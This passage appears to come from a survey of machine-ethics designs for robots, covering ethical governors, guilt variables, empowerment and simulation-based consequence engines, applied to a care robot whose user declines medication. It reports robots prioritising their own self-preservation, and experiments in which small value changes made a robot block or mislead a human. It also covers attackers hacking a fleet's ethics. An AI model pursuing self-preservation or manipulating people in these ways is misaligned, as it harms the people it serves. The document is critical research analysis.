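The origin field partly explains this. The rules about anger cite a manual that, according to the paper's references, is for treating substance abuse. They also draw on advice about handling angry patients. That advice, which includes telling patients that certain behaviours are not allowed, seems a poor fit for people whose main difficulty is that others cannot read their faces. An occupational therapy expert on Parkinson's disease reviewed the draft and said that the robot's responses should not blame patients. The expert also asked for safety to outrank every other rule and for more use of each patient's diagnosis and personal information. Shim and Arkin revised the rules and responses accordingly. The review was useful, but it came from one person, who was neither a patient nor a family caregiver.

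### The interview study with older adults

Shim, Arkin, and Michael Pettinati then implemented the governor on a humanoid and presented the results in 2017. According to Winfield and colleagues, the robot could sense how loudly the patient spoke, when the patient stood up to leave, and when the other person asked the patient to take medicine. The tests covered four scenarios: yelling, quiet, leaving the room, and safety. In the safety scenario, the robot could warn that the patient's records showed an earlier reaction to the medicine.

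That scenario is close to the care robot's problem and shows how much the governor relies on its records. A recorded reaction gives the robot a specific reason to object to a dose. It has no rule for the care robot's situation, where a patient declines a safe medicine.

For the evaluation, the researchers recorded the robot's interventions on video and showed them to people aged 60 or older, their target population. They then interviewed these viewers about the robot's actions and whether its responses were appropriate. Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, reports that the simulated situations confirmed that the robot intervened at the right time and in the right manner, and that the interviews provided feedback for improving the rules and behaviours. The page doesn't give the number of participants or a breakdown of their answers, so it supports only the conclusion that older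 viewers gave the researchers opinions they could use in a redesign.

The method is limited because people watching a video can judge whether a remark sounds polite, but do not feel what it is like when a robot tells them to calm down in front of their caregiver. The page describes the participants by age, without mentioning whether they had Parkinson's disease. Because the researchers staged the interactions, the study could not show whether a real relationship improves over weeks with the robot in the room.

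*Are Robots Ready for Administering Health Status Surveys* (Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, 2015) compared a robot interviewer with a human one among people who do have the disease. Participants reacted positively to the robot but preferred the human, and the robot maintained their dignity as well as the human did. This is encouraging for the project, although asking someone survey questions is much less delicate than correcting their behaviour.

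In 2019, Pettinati and Arkin questioned the 2015 governor's triggers, arguing that loudness alone is not enough to identify a damaged relationship. Their example is a patient who sits quietly while her caregiver says that she seems depressed. She is not depressed and feels she is managing well, but she avoids openly disagreeing with someone whose care she needs. Both are dissatisfied, though neither raises their voice. The governor might respond to her silence by asking her to join in, which would not correct the caregiver's mistake. Pettinati and Arkin wanted robots to help both people express themselves and understand each other, without prescribing how they should behave.

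Their 2019 experiment did not test such a robot. It placed students in staged disagreements beside a robot that took no part, to provide a baseline for later comparison. In 28 usable sessions, the robot appeared to have little influence on the conversation.

### A learned risk score for robot arms

Hand-written rules don't cover situations their writers did not anticipate, and some researchers hope machine learning can fill the gaps. In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) propose a "neuro-symbolic" governor for robot arms, meaning one that combines a neural network with explicit rules.

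The governor receives a written description of the task. DistilBERT, a small language model, reads the description and estimates the probability that the task is ethically unacceptable. The two researchers trained it for this on the commonsense part of ETHICS, a dataset of short descriptions of actions with labels for whether each is morally acceptable. A formula then converts the model's output into a risk score:

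> R = 0.6 · p_unsafe + 0.2 · (1 − max p) + 0.2 · Var(p)  (4)

Here p is the pair of probabilities for "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and p_unsafe is the probability of "unacceptable". The middle term grows as the model becomes less certain, and the last term is the variance of the two probabilities. If R is below a preset threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise, it moves to a safe pose.

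With only two categories, the variance is greatest when the model is certain and zero when it is undecided, so the last term counteracts the middle one. Together they always add between 0.05 and 0.10 to the score, under any standard definition of variance. The score is therefore roughly 0.6 times the model's estimate plus a near-constant, and the threshold works roughly like a cut-off on the original probability.

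The paper reports that risk scores clustered around 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.65 to 0.70, and presents this as a sign that the governor separates routine tasks from dangerous ones. Those values are close to the lowest and highest that the formula can produce, so the clusters show that the model was usually confident, but not whether it was correct.

The paper's introduction refers to symbolic reasoning about obligations and to formal conditions for compliance, but the only explicit rule in the published algorithm is the comparison with the threshold. It has no store of prohibitions like Arkin's. When this governor stops the arm, it can report a score of 0.6, whereas Arkin's could report that the target was too close to a cemetery. An engineer trying to correct a bad decision would learn more from the second report.

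On the validation data, the model correctly classified 1,173 acceptable cases and 866 unacceptable ones. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable cases and passed 419 unacceptable ones. Its accuracy was about 73 percent, compared with about 54 percent for calling every case acceptable. It missed roughly a third of the unacceptable cases, which is more worrying for a safety check. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut call the governor a conservative filter, but a conservative filter would produce more false alarms than misses. A lower threshold would catch more unacceptable tasks but also interrupt more harmless ones, and it is hard to choose the right threshold without knowing how serious each kind of error is.

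The model also overfitted, meaning it learned its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Its error fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training data but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the validation data. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest more varied data and stronger rules.

The researchers also did not test the governor on a real robot. They mention an experimental robot-arm platform in the introduction, but in the method section they describe simulated task descriptions that vary in hazard level and distance from people, and in the conclusion they leave real-robot trials to future work. The governor scores the wording of a task, so "put the pan on the table" gets the same score whether the kitchen is empty or a child is reaching across the table. The researchers intend it to work alongside conventional safety controllers that do sense such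 hazards, and they plan to add vision and proximity sensing.

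## Guilt, empathy and empowerment inside the motivational system

Arkin's military governor evaluates an action before the robot takes it, but cannot respond if the action turns out worse than expected. His laboratory built a second component, the ethical adaptor, for that case. The adaptor tracks a variable called guilt, which increases when the robot does unexpected harm, and takes away capabilities as guilt grows. Guilt is thus an ethical signal that shapes what the robot does alongside ordinary drives, such as the one for battery charge.

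### A guilt variable that disables weapons

Arkin and colleagues chose guilt from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's list of moral emotions, which also includes shame, compassion and gratitude. People feel guilt about a particular act and shame about themselves as a whole, so guilt suits a machine that should change one kind of behaviour and keep the rest. Arkin and colleagues state in a footnote that the robot does not feel anything and that "guilt" refers only to a variable.

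Guilt can rise because an operator criticises the robot, or because the robot finds fault with its own results. Before an armed drone fires, the governor forecasts the harm to civilians, friendly forces and buildings. Afterwards the robot estimates the actual harm from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground. If the actual harm exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the adaptor computes an amount of guilt:

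> Guilt = a(β − θ), where β = Σ σ_k β_k + τ  (5)

Each β_k is the quantity of one kind of harm, such as the number of civilians killed, and σ_k is its weight. τ is an extra amount from the operator. Together these terms make up β, the guilt-inducing power of the situation. θ is a guilt threshold that each robot receives at the start of a mission, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the mission's importance. The psychologists Smits and De Boeck had used the same expression to model how likely a person is to feel guilty, and Arkin's laboratory turned it into a measure of how much guilt the robot should register.

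The adaptor adds each new amount to a running total. Each class of weapon has its own threshold, lowest for the most destructive weapons, and the robot can no longer use a class once the total passes that threshold. At the maximum total, it can't use any weapons but can still do reconnaissance.

In one simulated mission, a drone bombs a target after forecasting no harm to civilians or their buildings. Two civilians die and the blast badly damages a nearby building. The weights are 1 for each civilian death, 50 for deaths beyond what the mission allows and 25 for excess damage to buildings. The mission is of medium importance, so the multiplier a is 0.75 and guilt is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75. The drone can no longer use its bombs, so it attacks the next target with missiles. More civilians die and guilt reaches its maximum of 100. The adaptor then disables every weapon until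 an operator overrides it or people review the mission.

The deaths contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest comes from the forecast being wrong. If the governor had forecast both the deaths and the damage to the building, and the mission had allowed them, the robot's self-assessment would have added nothing. That makes sense for a component meant to correct a bad forecaster, but it differs from what people usually mean by guilt.

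Arkin and colleagues say they assigned the weights arbitrarily, as placeholders in a proof of concept. They suggest that later versions could set the weights through simulation or learning. Someone would still have to decide which outcomes are worse, and by how much.

### The same formula in a home

Suppose the care robot has approached its user several times about the overdue medication. It expected a calm reply each time, but it observed two episodes of distress and received one complaint.

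| Event | Number (β_k) | Weight (σ_k) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User distress | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Complaint | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With τ = 0, β is 5. If θ = 1 and a = 0.5, guilt is 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2. This exceeds the threshold of 1.5 for approaching the user uninvited, so the robot loses that capability. It can still come when the user calls and contact a nurse if the designer has given those actions higher thresholds. The guilt variable helps here because, without it, a reminder drive that falls only when the user takes the medicine would have kept the robot asking.

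The result depends heavily on how the robot groups the events. The calculation above treats all three as one situation, but if they happen on separate days, the formula subtracts θ each time. Each episode of distress then adds 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, and the complaint adds 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. The total is 1, so the robot keeps its permission to approach. A robot that upset somebody a little every day would therefore accumulate guilt more slowly than one that did the same harm in an afternoon, which seems backwards for care work.

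The scaling factor is harder to defend. In the military scheme it is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the bombing that added 57.75 points of guilt would have added only 38.5 in a high-priority mission. In the home, a designer who considers medication very important might set the factor to 0.25, and guilt would drop to 1. Some allowance for urgency is sensible, because a missed heart tablet may justify a second knock on the door, but the user is just as upset whatever the task. It would be better to record the full amount of guilt and raise the threshold for urgent tasks. The decision on any single task would be the same, and the robot's log would show how much distress the robot had caused.

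Guilt also never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes. A mission ends and a review follows, but a care robot may live with the same person for years. Even if it rarely caused trouble, its guilt could build up until it lost every capability. Letting guilt fade would prevent this, but the robot would then start approaching the user again simply because time had passed. Arkin and colleagues mention a psychological model in which a guilty person avoids whoever they have offended until there is a chance to make amends. Similarly, a home robot's guilt could fall when the user invites it back. The invitation would be good evidence that the user wants it there, although someone who depends on the robot may have little choice.

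### Guilt as a running total of violations

A more recent design uses guilt mainly as information for the people who supervise the robot. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter between a robot's controller and its motors. Each norm has a function that turns negative when the robot breaks it, by an amount that reflects how badly. The filter adds up the weighted violations, written Ψ, and looks for an action that keeps them low while staying close to the action that the controller proposed, u_base:

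> u* = the action u that minimises ‖u − u_base‖² + η · Ψ(u)  (6)

Here η sets how strongly violations count. Arkin's governor permits or blocks an action, whereas this filter can make a small correction, such as steering a little wider. "Mechanical guilt" is the sum of violations over time:

> G_T = Σ γ^t · Ψ_t, for t from 0 to T  (7)

The discount γ is at most 1. Supervisors can read the sum as it grows, but no capability disappears when it passes a threshold.

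If γ is below 1, later violations count for less, so a robot that starts well and deteriorates gets a better score than one that starts badly and improves. The sum also can't fall, because no violation is negative. Yet Batzorig and colleagues define their ultimate goal, a state of mutual trust called "resonant dependability", as expected guilt approaching zero over time. Taken literally, this definition means that only a robot that never broke a norm could reach that state.

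The proofs show that the penalty is zero exactly when the robot satisfies every norm, that a best correction exists under mild conditions, and that weighting violations more heavily never increases the expected guilt of the best policy. These results are useful checks on the mathematics, but they don't help anyone choose the norms.

The experimental evidence comes from small simulations. In the largest, four agents crossed a shared space on the way to their own goals, over 200 episodes. Without the filter, at least one pair of agents was too close in 18.7 percent of time steps. A filter that considered only each agent's own norms reduced this to 17.9 percent. The full version, which also considered norms for pairs and the group, reduced it to 2.4 percent, while task completion fell from 96.4 to 91.5 percent. This is a good result for collision avoidance, where a program can measure a violation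 in centimetres, but it gives little reason to expect the same from norms about distress or dignity. Batzorig and colleagues acknowledge that the filter needs norms specified in advance, and leave tests on physical robots and comparisons with ethical governors to later work.

### Planned empathy for patients with Parkinson's disease

Arkin's project on Parkinson's disease extended the adaptor from guilt to empathy. *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots* (Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, 2014) set out the plan when the project began. Patients can describe their own moods accurately, but listeners often discount what they say because the patients' faces are blank, a symptom known as facial masking. The robot would learn a patient's moods and character through conversations at home. It could then warn a clinician that a first impression of the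 patient might be wrong, or report that a low mood had persisted.

It might also suggest better questions. In an earlier study that the plan cites, people with Parkinson's showed more engagement and less hopelessness when interviewers asked what had been satisfying in the past week than when they asked what had been difficult.

The plan reuses equation 5 to decide how much empathy the robot should show, replacing guilt with empathy. The factor a here depends on how necessary an empathic response is. A greater need presumably raises empathy, whereas an important mission lowers guilt. The robot would express the result through words, gestures and how close it stands.

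The plan does not list or weight the events that should produce empathy. For a drone, the designers could count deaths and damaged buildings. What to count with a patient is much less obvious, and facial masking removes the most familiar cue to how the patient feels.

Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen list privacy among the parts of dignity that a robot should protect, along with autonomy, self-respect and freedom from pain. A robot that repeats in a clinic what it heard at home could easily violate that privacy, so the patient would need control over what it reports. They also concede that giving a robot artificial emotions is a deliberate way to encourage people to become attached to it, which can do harm if unchecked. To remedy this, they propose building moral models into the robot. They had not yet tested any of this with patients, and wrote that studies with people would be necessary.

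### Robots with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. They propose that machines, like living things, should have self-preservation as their own overarching goal.

Robots such as Maggie already regulate their battery charge, but Man and Damasio want a robot with a body vulnerable to damage. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they suggest soft materials with embedded sensors, so that the robot could detect a cut in its skin. They also suggest using deep learning to connect its internal condition with what is happening around it. The robot's awareness of its own condition would be its equivalent of feeling. They expect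 it to discover basic goals and values without a designer supplying them.

Man and Damasio base ethical behavior in robots on two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". They contend that a robot capable of genuine feeling would behave ethically and sociably if there were also an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others.

The Science News report calls this a bit optimistic and notes that a robot built around its own survival, which Asimov's laws put last, might need extra safeguards. The care robot's choice between its charger and the overdue medicine shows why. The proposal also depends on genuine feeling, which sensors and a drive to survive may not be enough to produce. Even a robot that shared its user's distress might not help, because it could relieve its own distress by leaving the room.

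Man has since tested the link in simulation. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, modelled two agents on an experiment in which monkeys share food through a mesh. Only one agent has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. An agent with high energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low energy at each step. If either agent stays low for ten steps, the run ends. In some runs, the agent with food tried to reduce a combined drive:

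> D = D_self + w · D_partner, with w = 0.5  (8)

The agent rarely passed food when its reward depended only on its own energy, and it did not learn to share even when it could observe its partner's energy. It shared only when its reward depended on both agents' energy. With this combined reward but no way to observe its partner, it passed food constantly, whether or not the partner needed it. When it could also observe its partner, it passed food more selectively.

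This result is not very surprising because, without the second term in equation 8, the agent can only lose by giving food away, as Yoshida and Man show before running the simulation. The more useful finding is that noticing a need is separate from being motivated to meet it. A care robot that had the motivation but couldn't notice needs would keep offering help at random.

In a further experiment, the agent had to infer its partner's energy from the partner's "expression". It learned how its own expressions related to its energy, then applied the same relation to the partner. In a small grid world, the pair survived for about 350 steps when the agent only observed the partner, about 2,150 with the combined drive, and 2,600 to 2,800 with both. But Yoshida and Man gave the two agents identical expressions. A robot's battery level has no natural counterpart in a human face, so this method would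 not transfer easily to people, and it would fail for a patient with facial masking.

### Keeping a person's options open

A designer who uses drives has to specify which state is good. Empowerment avoids this by measuring how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives, whatever the agent happens to want. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed it as a general guide for robots that work near people. Its definition comes from information theory:

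> E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)  (9)

A is the agent's sequence of actions over a set number of steps, and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the sensor readings. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) for choosing the actions. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information a communication line can carry, and here the line runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its sensors. If the actions fully determine the sensor readings, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

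Suppose the care robot's user can reach eight places in the flat within the next minute, so the user's empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the robot then parks in the hallway, the user can reach only the armchair and the window, and their empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A robot that maximises the user's empowerment would compare the places where it could stand, then move out of the hallway. It would not need a rule about hallways or have to know where the user wants to go.

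Salge and Polani use three versions of empowerment as rough counterparts to Asimov's laws. The robot's own empowerment gives it a reason to preserve itself, because a broken robot has no empowerment. The person's empowerment gives the robot a reason to protect them and not obstruct them. Transfer empowerment measures how far the person's actions affect what the robot perceives, and it encourages the robot to stay within reach and respond predictably.

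In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot has a reason to block it, even without a programmed rule about lasers. The effect appears only when the person is near enough to the laser to get past it. The person's empowerment is low when the robot stands right next to them, because the robot is in the way.

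These calculations cover simple two-dimensional scenes. In a real home, the robot would also need to recognise the person, predict the results of their actions and model what they can perceive. The computation also grows quickly with the number of steps. Salge and Polani do not claim that the measure is a complete ethics.

### Where empowerment misjudges a person's good

Counting options ignores how much each one matters to the user. A user who can reach only two places is better off if they are the bathroom and the telephone than if they are two cupboards, but the measure gives 1 bit either way. It also treats a drop from eight places to four the same as a drop from two to one, since each halves the options and so lowers the measure by 1 bit. Most people would mind the second drop much more, because it leaves them with no choice.

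The effect of an action on empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead the robot looks. Locking a balcony door lowers the empowerment of a user with dementia over a few minutes, but might raise it over a year by preventing a fall. Salge and Polani compare this to environmental laws, which restrict people now to limit damage later, and they think the measure works best for immediate obstruction. Two robots that both maximise empowerment could also respond differently to the overdue medicine. One that looks a few minutes ahead would leave the tablets within reach and let the user decide. One that looks months ahead might predict that untreated illness will confine the user to bed, and urge the user to take them.

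The designer's choice of sensors also determines what the measure can include. If the robot models only the user's position, it will protect mobility and ignore the view from the window. It will not register pain or loneliness unless they change what the user can do.

A robot that values its own empowerment may keep away from people it cannot predict. In a computer game that Salge and Polani discuss, a companion character avoided standing where the player could shoot it, until its designers had it assume that the player meant well. In a care home, such a robot might avoid the residents who need the most help, because their behaviour may be the hardest to predict.

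The three versions of empowerment can also conflict. When enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion saved itself first and let the player take minor damage. Salge and Polani argue that this can be in the player's interest, because a surviving companion can help later. They conjecture that a long enough forecast of human empowerment would produce the right balance on its own. They have not shown this, so designers still have to choose how much weight to give each version.

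A robot that empowers its user may disempower other people in the home. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander in grids with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to maximise a form of the user's empowerment, and the study compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. The rate changed with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

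Yang and colleagues designed the grids to produce such conflicts, so the percentages do not predict how often they would happen in homes. The simulated bystander also never adapted to the assistant, whereas a real person would. But a flat with two residents and one corridor is structured much like the grids. A robot that moves a chair out of its user's way may leave it in front of the other resident's door without changing the user's score.

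## Simulating the consequences of actions

A robot that tries to keep a person's options open has to predict how its movements will affect that person. Winfield's harm-minimising robots use prediction more directly, by simulating each possible action before choosing one. Unlike Arkin's governor, a simulation can reveal a danger that nobody wrote into a constraint, such as a person walking towards a hole. This works only if the simulation includes the hole and models the person's movement realistically.

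### The consequence engine

Winfield wrote in an introductory book on robotics that robots cannot be ethical, but he had changed his mind by the time of Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013). He drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of creatures that generate possible actions and test them before acting. A robot could do the same with an internal model, a simulation of itself and its surroundings that runs while the robot works.

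Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built such a mechanism and called it a consequence engine. It runs beside the robot's ordinary controller, which can work without it. At the start of each cycle, the engine receives the current positions of the robot and anyone else in the area. It simulates each of the robot's candidate actions in turn, assuming that the others carry on as they were, and records where everyone ends up. An evaluator then gives the robot and each person a danger score for that outcome. A rule compares the scores for all the candidates, and the engine sends weighted actions to the controller, which selects one.

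In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe and 10 means fatal:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects an action safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous for the person. Here that action is "ahead right", so the robot deliberately causes a minor collision to prevent a fall.

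Taken literally, the rule puts any reduction in a person's danger ahead of the robot's own safety, so the robot would drive into the hole even if that only saved someone from a bruise. The working robot followed a less strict rule. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), it scored each action with a weighted sum of four things: how close the action would bring it to its goal, whether it would be in danger, whether a "human" would be in danger, and how close it would come to the "humans". The priority of human safety therefore depended on the weights.

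### Keeping others out of a hole

The tests used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot, A, had the consequence engine. The other robots represented people and could not detect the hole. External cameras tracked every robot's position for A, and an external laptop ran the simulation about 600 times faster than real time. Every half second, the engine could simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough to test about 30 actions for 10 seconds each.

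On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. The team then added a second robot, H, which headed straight for the hole. In every run, A left its route and drove close enough to trigger H's collision avoidance, which turned H away.

The team then added a third robot, so that two "people" approached the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, A rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it usually had time to rescue at least one. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) explains that A sometimes "dithers": it starts towards one robot, detects the danger to the other, changes course and reaches neither in time.

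This happens partly because the engine starts afresh every half second. Restarting improves prediction, since errors in the simulation shrink as A gets closer to H, but it also means that nothing commits A to a rescue it has begun. The team could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but they thought ethicists should decide on such a rule. That is a fair reason not to rank one person above another, but a weaker one for leaving out a random choice, which ranks nobody and would probably have saved someone in many of the 14 failures. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov's later robots already used this solution, breaking an exact tie at random and then sticking to the result.

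### How the ethical layer scores an action

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to NAO humanoids, which are about 60 centimetres tall. They added an "ethical layer" to a controller with levels for goals, tasks and movements. The layer runs its loop about once a second.

The arena has two marked locations, A and B, and the robot first assumes that the human is heading for whichever is closer to the direction of their gaze. The controller then proposes up to five destinations for the robot: A, B, and three points along the human's expected path. It drops any destination that the robot could not reach before the human.

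For each remaining destination, the layer simulates both walks. It assumes that the human moves in a straight line, stops within half a metre of the robot, is less safe the closer they get to the dangerous location, and prefers the robot to follow orders. It converts each predicted final distance from the danger into a safety value:

> I = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))  (10)

Here d is the distance in metres. Someone who ends up at the dangerous location scores about 0.08, and someone half a metre away scores 0.92. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the two constants arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results. The layer then combines the values into the desirability of the action, D:

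> D = I_robot + 0.75 · O, if I_human > 0.75
>
> D = I_human, if I_human ≤ 0.75  (11)

O is 1 if the action follows an order from the human, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if there is no order. The human counts as safe with a safety score above 0.75, which corresponds to about 36 centimetres from the danger. The layer considers orders and the robot's own safety only when the human is safe, and the weight of 0.75 then normally puts orders first. The layer imposes the best action on the controller only if it scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. This margin stops the robot from switching back and forth over trivial differences.

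### Four experiments with two humanoids

Vanderelst and Winfield used Asimov's laws as a test case, without claiming that they are good rules. A blue NAO had the ethical layer, and a red NAO played the human. The blue robot could walk at about 8 centimetres a second and the red one at about 3, so the blue robot had time to intercept it. They ran each experiment five times. The scores below follow from equation 11, if a robot or human far from the danger has a safety value of 1:

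| Experiment | Set-up | Scores | What the blue robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Its initial goal is the dangerous location; the human stands still and gives no order | Safe location 1.00, dangerous location 0.08 | Went to the safe location |
| 2. Obedience | As in 1, but the human orders it to the dangerous location | Obey 0.83, disobey 0.25 | Went to the dangerous location |
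| 3. Human safety | The human walks towards danger; the robot's goal is elsewhere | Intercept up to 1.00, carry on 0.08 | Stopped the human, then went to its goal |
| 4. Safety against obedience | As in 3, but the human has ordered the robot to go elsewhere | Intercept up to 0.25, obey 0.08 | Stopped the human, then carried out the order |

In the third experiment, the robot came closer to the danger than the human did, which shows that it put the human's safety before its own.

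The fourth experiment is harder to reconcile with the published function, because the largest possible gap between a full rescue and obedience is 0.17, below the margin of 0.2 required for the robot to intervene. The preprint *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) gives an earlier function that does explain the intervention. It scores only the human's safety once there is an order, so rescue easily scores higher than obedience.

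The published function also weakens the priority of human safety. A rescue that breaks an order can score at most 0.25. If obeying would leave the human 20 centimetres from the danger, equation 10 gives 0.38, so obeying scores higher even though the human counts as unsafe. The robot would disobey only to prevent something close to the worst outcome. Vanderelst and Winfield describe disobedience as a response to catastrophic results, but Asimov's First Law is not limited to such cases. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a later version that compares the simulated outcomes using written rules that rank one action above another. This should avoid the problem, because safety and obedience no longer have to fit on one scale.

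The experiments show that a humanoid can run the loop in real time and act on the result, but they are poor evidence about whether it could protect people. The programmers had built the red robot to match the layer's assumptions by walking slowly in a straight line and stopping half a metre from the blue one.

### Rescuing the wrong person first

In their 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield also tested two "humans" walking towards two dangerous locations. The software was the same, except that the layer added up the safety values of both humans. The robot went to the slower human, who was further from danger and had more time. A sensible rescuer would first have stopped the one closest to danger and then tried to reach the other.

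This happened because the layer evaluates one action at a time. It picks the single destination with the best predicted total and cannot represent a plan to save one person and then the other. In ten more runs, the team set both humans to the same speed, but random variation made one slower, and the robot still went to that one.

Unlike the e-puck, which dithered, this robot consistently made a choice that its designers had not foreseen and called unethical, although each part of the scoring looked reasonable. They proposed using formal verification to find such behaviour before a robot goes into use.

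### The dark side of ethical robots

A robot that can predict what will help somebody can also predict what will harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two marked positions on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. The red robot again played the human and chose a button without knowing which was correct. The blue robot knew, and it could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either one.

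With the original layer, the blue robot stood still if the human was heading for the correct button and otherwise pointed to the correct one. The researchers then made very small changes to how the layer valued outcomes and left the rest of the software alone. One change produced a competitive robot, which went to the correct button itself and blocked the human if necessary. Another produced an aggressive robot, which pointed the human away from the correct button even though it gained nothing by doing so. They ran each robot six times, three with the human starting towards the correct button and three towards the incorrect one.

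Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", because helping and harming someone depend on the same predictions. The experiment shows that little of an ethical layer is specific to ethics. It doesn't measure how easily a robot could manipulate people, because the red robot was programmed to trust every gesture, whereas a human player might stop trusting the gestures after losing once.

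Vanderelst and Winfield's conclusion became more pessimistic between the two versions of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. In the 2016 preprint, they still advocated ethical robots, provided that laws and other forms of governance prevented misuse. In the published version (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), they described three risks: a manufacturer might secretly program a robot to exploit its users, a user or technician might choose bad settings, and an attacker might change the rules of a whole fleet. They thought that even strong governance left "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into robots whose failure could injure people.

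Winfield had been more hopeful in Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016). He thought the benefits far outweighed the risks and that engineers should make a robot's ethics impossible to hack. The robot could contact a secure server, which would issue a cryptographic ticket to switch on its ethical functions. The 2018 paper describes the same safeguard as unlikely to stop a determined attacker, who might steal the keys.

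The paper and the preprint also differ on what the robot should do if the check fails. In the preprint it shuts down, but in the 2018 paper it carries on without its explicit ethics. For a care robot, this is a choice between leaving the user without help and letting the robot act without ethical checks.

### What the care robot would have to simulate

Vanderelst and Winfield discuss a case close to the care robot's in their 2016 preprint on the architecture. A patient refuses medicine, and the robot should keep reminding her as long as the predicted harm or benefit is above a threshold. They argue that their layer could do this, with a health worker or a database supplying the predictions. This is plausible, but most of the prediction would then come from a stored estimate instead of simulation. The robot would also need to predict how the patient will respond to another reminder, and a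 medical database is unlikely to contain that information.

The care robot therefore needs a model of its user, a time horizon and a value for the refusal. Equation 11 shows how they interact if the user's health replaces distance from danger, battery charge replaces the robot's safety, and the refusal counts as an order to leave the matter alone. The numbers are illustrative:

| Action | Battery | Order (O) | User's safety in 1 hour | D | User's safety in 12 hours | D |
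|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the charger and drop the subject | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Remind the user again | 0.5 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.25 | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| Call the nurse | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If the robot looks an hour ahead, the missed dose has not yet done any harm, and going to the charger clearly ranks highest. If it looks twelve hours ahead, the user is in danger without the medicine, and calling the nurse ranks highest. The facts and the rule are the same in both cases, so the designer who sets how far ahead the robot looks has made much of the ethical decision.

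The main obstacle to a longer horizon is predicting human behaviour, since a robot cannot simulate a person's next twelve hours by extending their current path in a straight line. Computing time is a smaller problem. At the speed of the e-puck simulator, twelve hours would take 72 seconds per action, and a robot dealing with an overdue tablet can usually wait a few minutes. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) makes a similar point about Arkin's healthcare governor, which has more time to reason than a robot preventing an accident.

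The result depends just as much on the value given to the refusal. The table gives the call a value of 0 because the user refused the medicine and said nothing about the nurse. If the designer decides that the call also overrides the user's wishes, its score falls to −0.25. The charger option then scores highest, at 0.2, even though the robot predicts serious harm. The preprint's function considers only the human's safety once there is an order, so calling the nurse would score highest, at 0.9, whatever the user's objection. Neither result seems right for every medicine and every user.

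Simulation cannot supply this value. Dennis and Fisher note that it is a poor way to detect risks to a person's autonomy, and that it probably can't be used to judge privacy within a small group such as a family and its health workers. They suggest that a robot may first have to find out what somebody wants and how strongly they want it. In their example, a home robot checks that a smoker knows the dangers and, if so, lets them smoke. The care robot could likewise ask why the user declined. But the ethical layer would undervalue the question because it evaluates single actions. Asking doesn't change the user's health or the battery, but it could help the robot choose better afterwards.

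### When the model of the person is wrong

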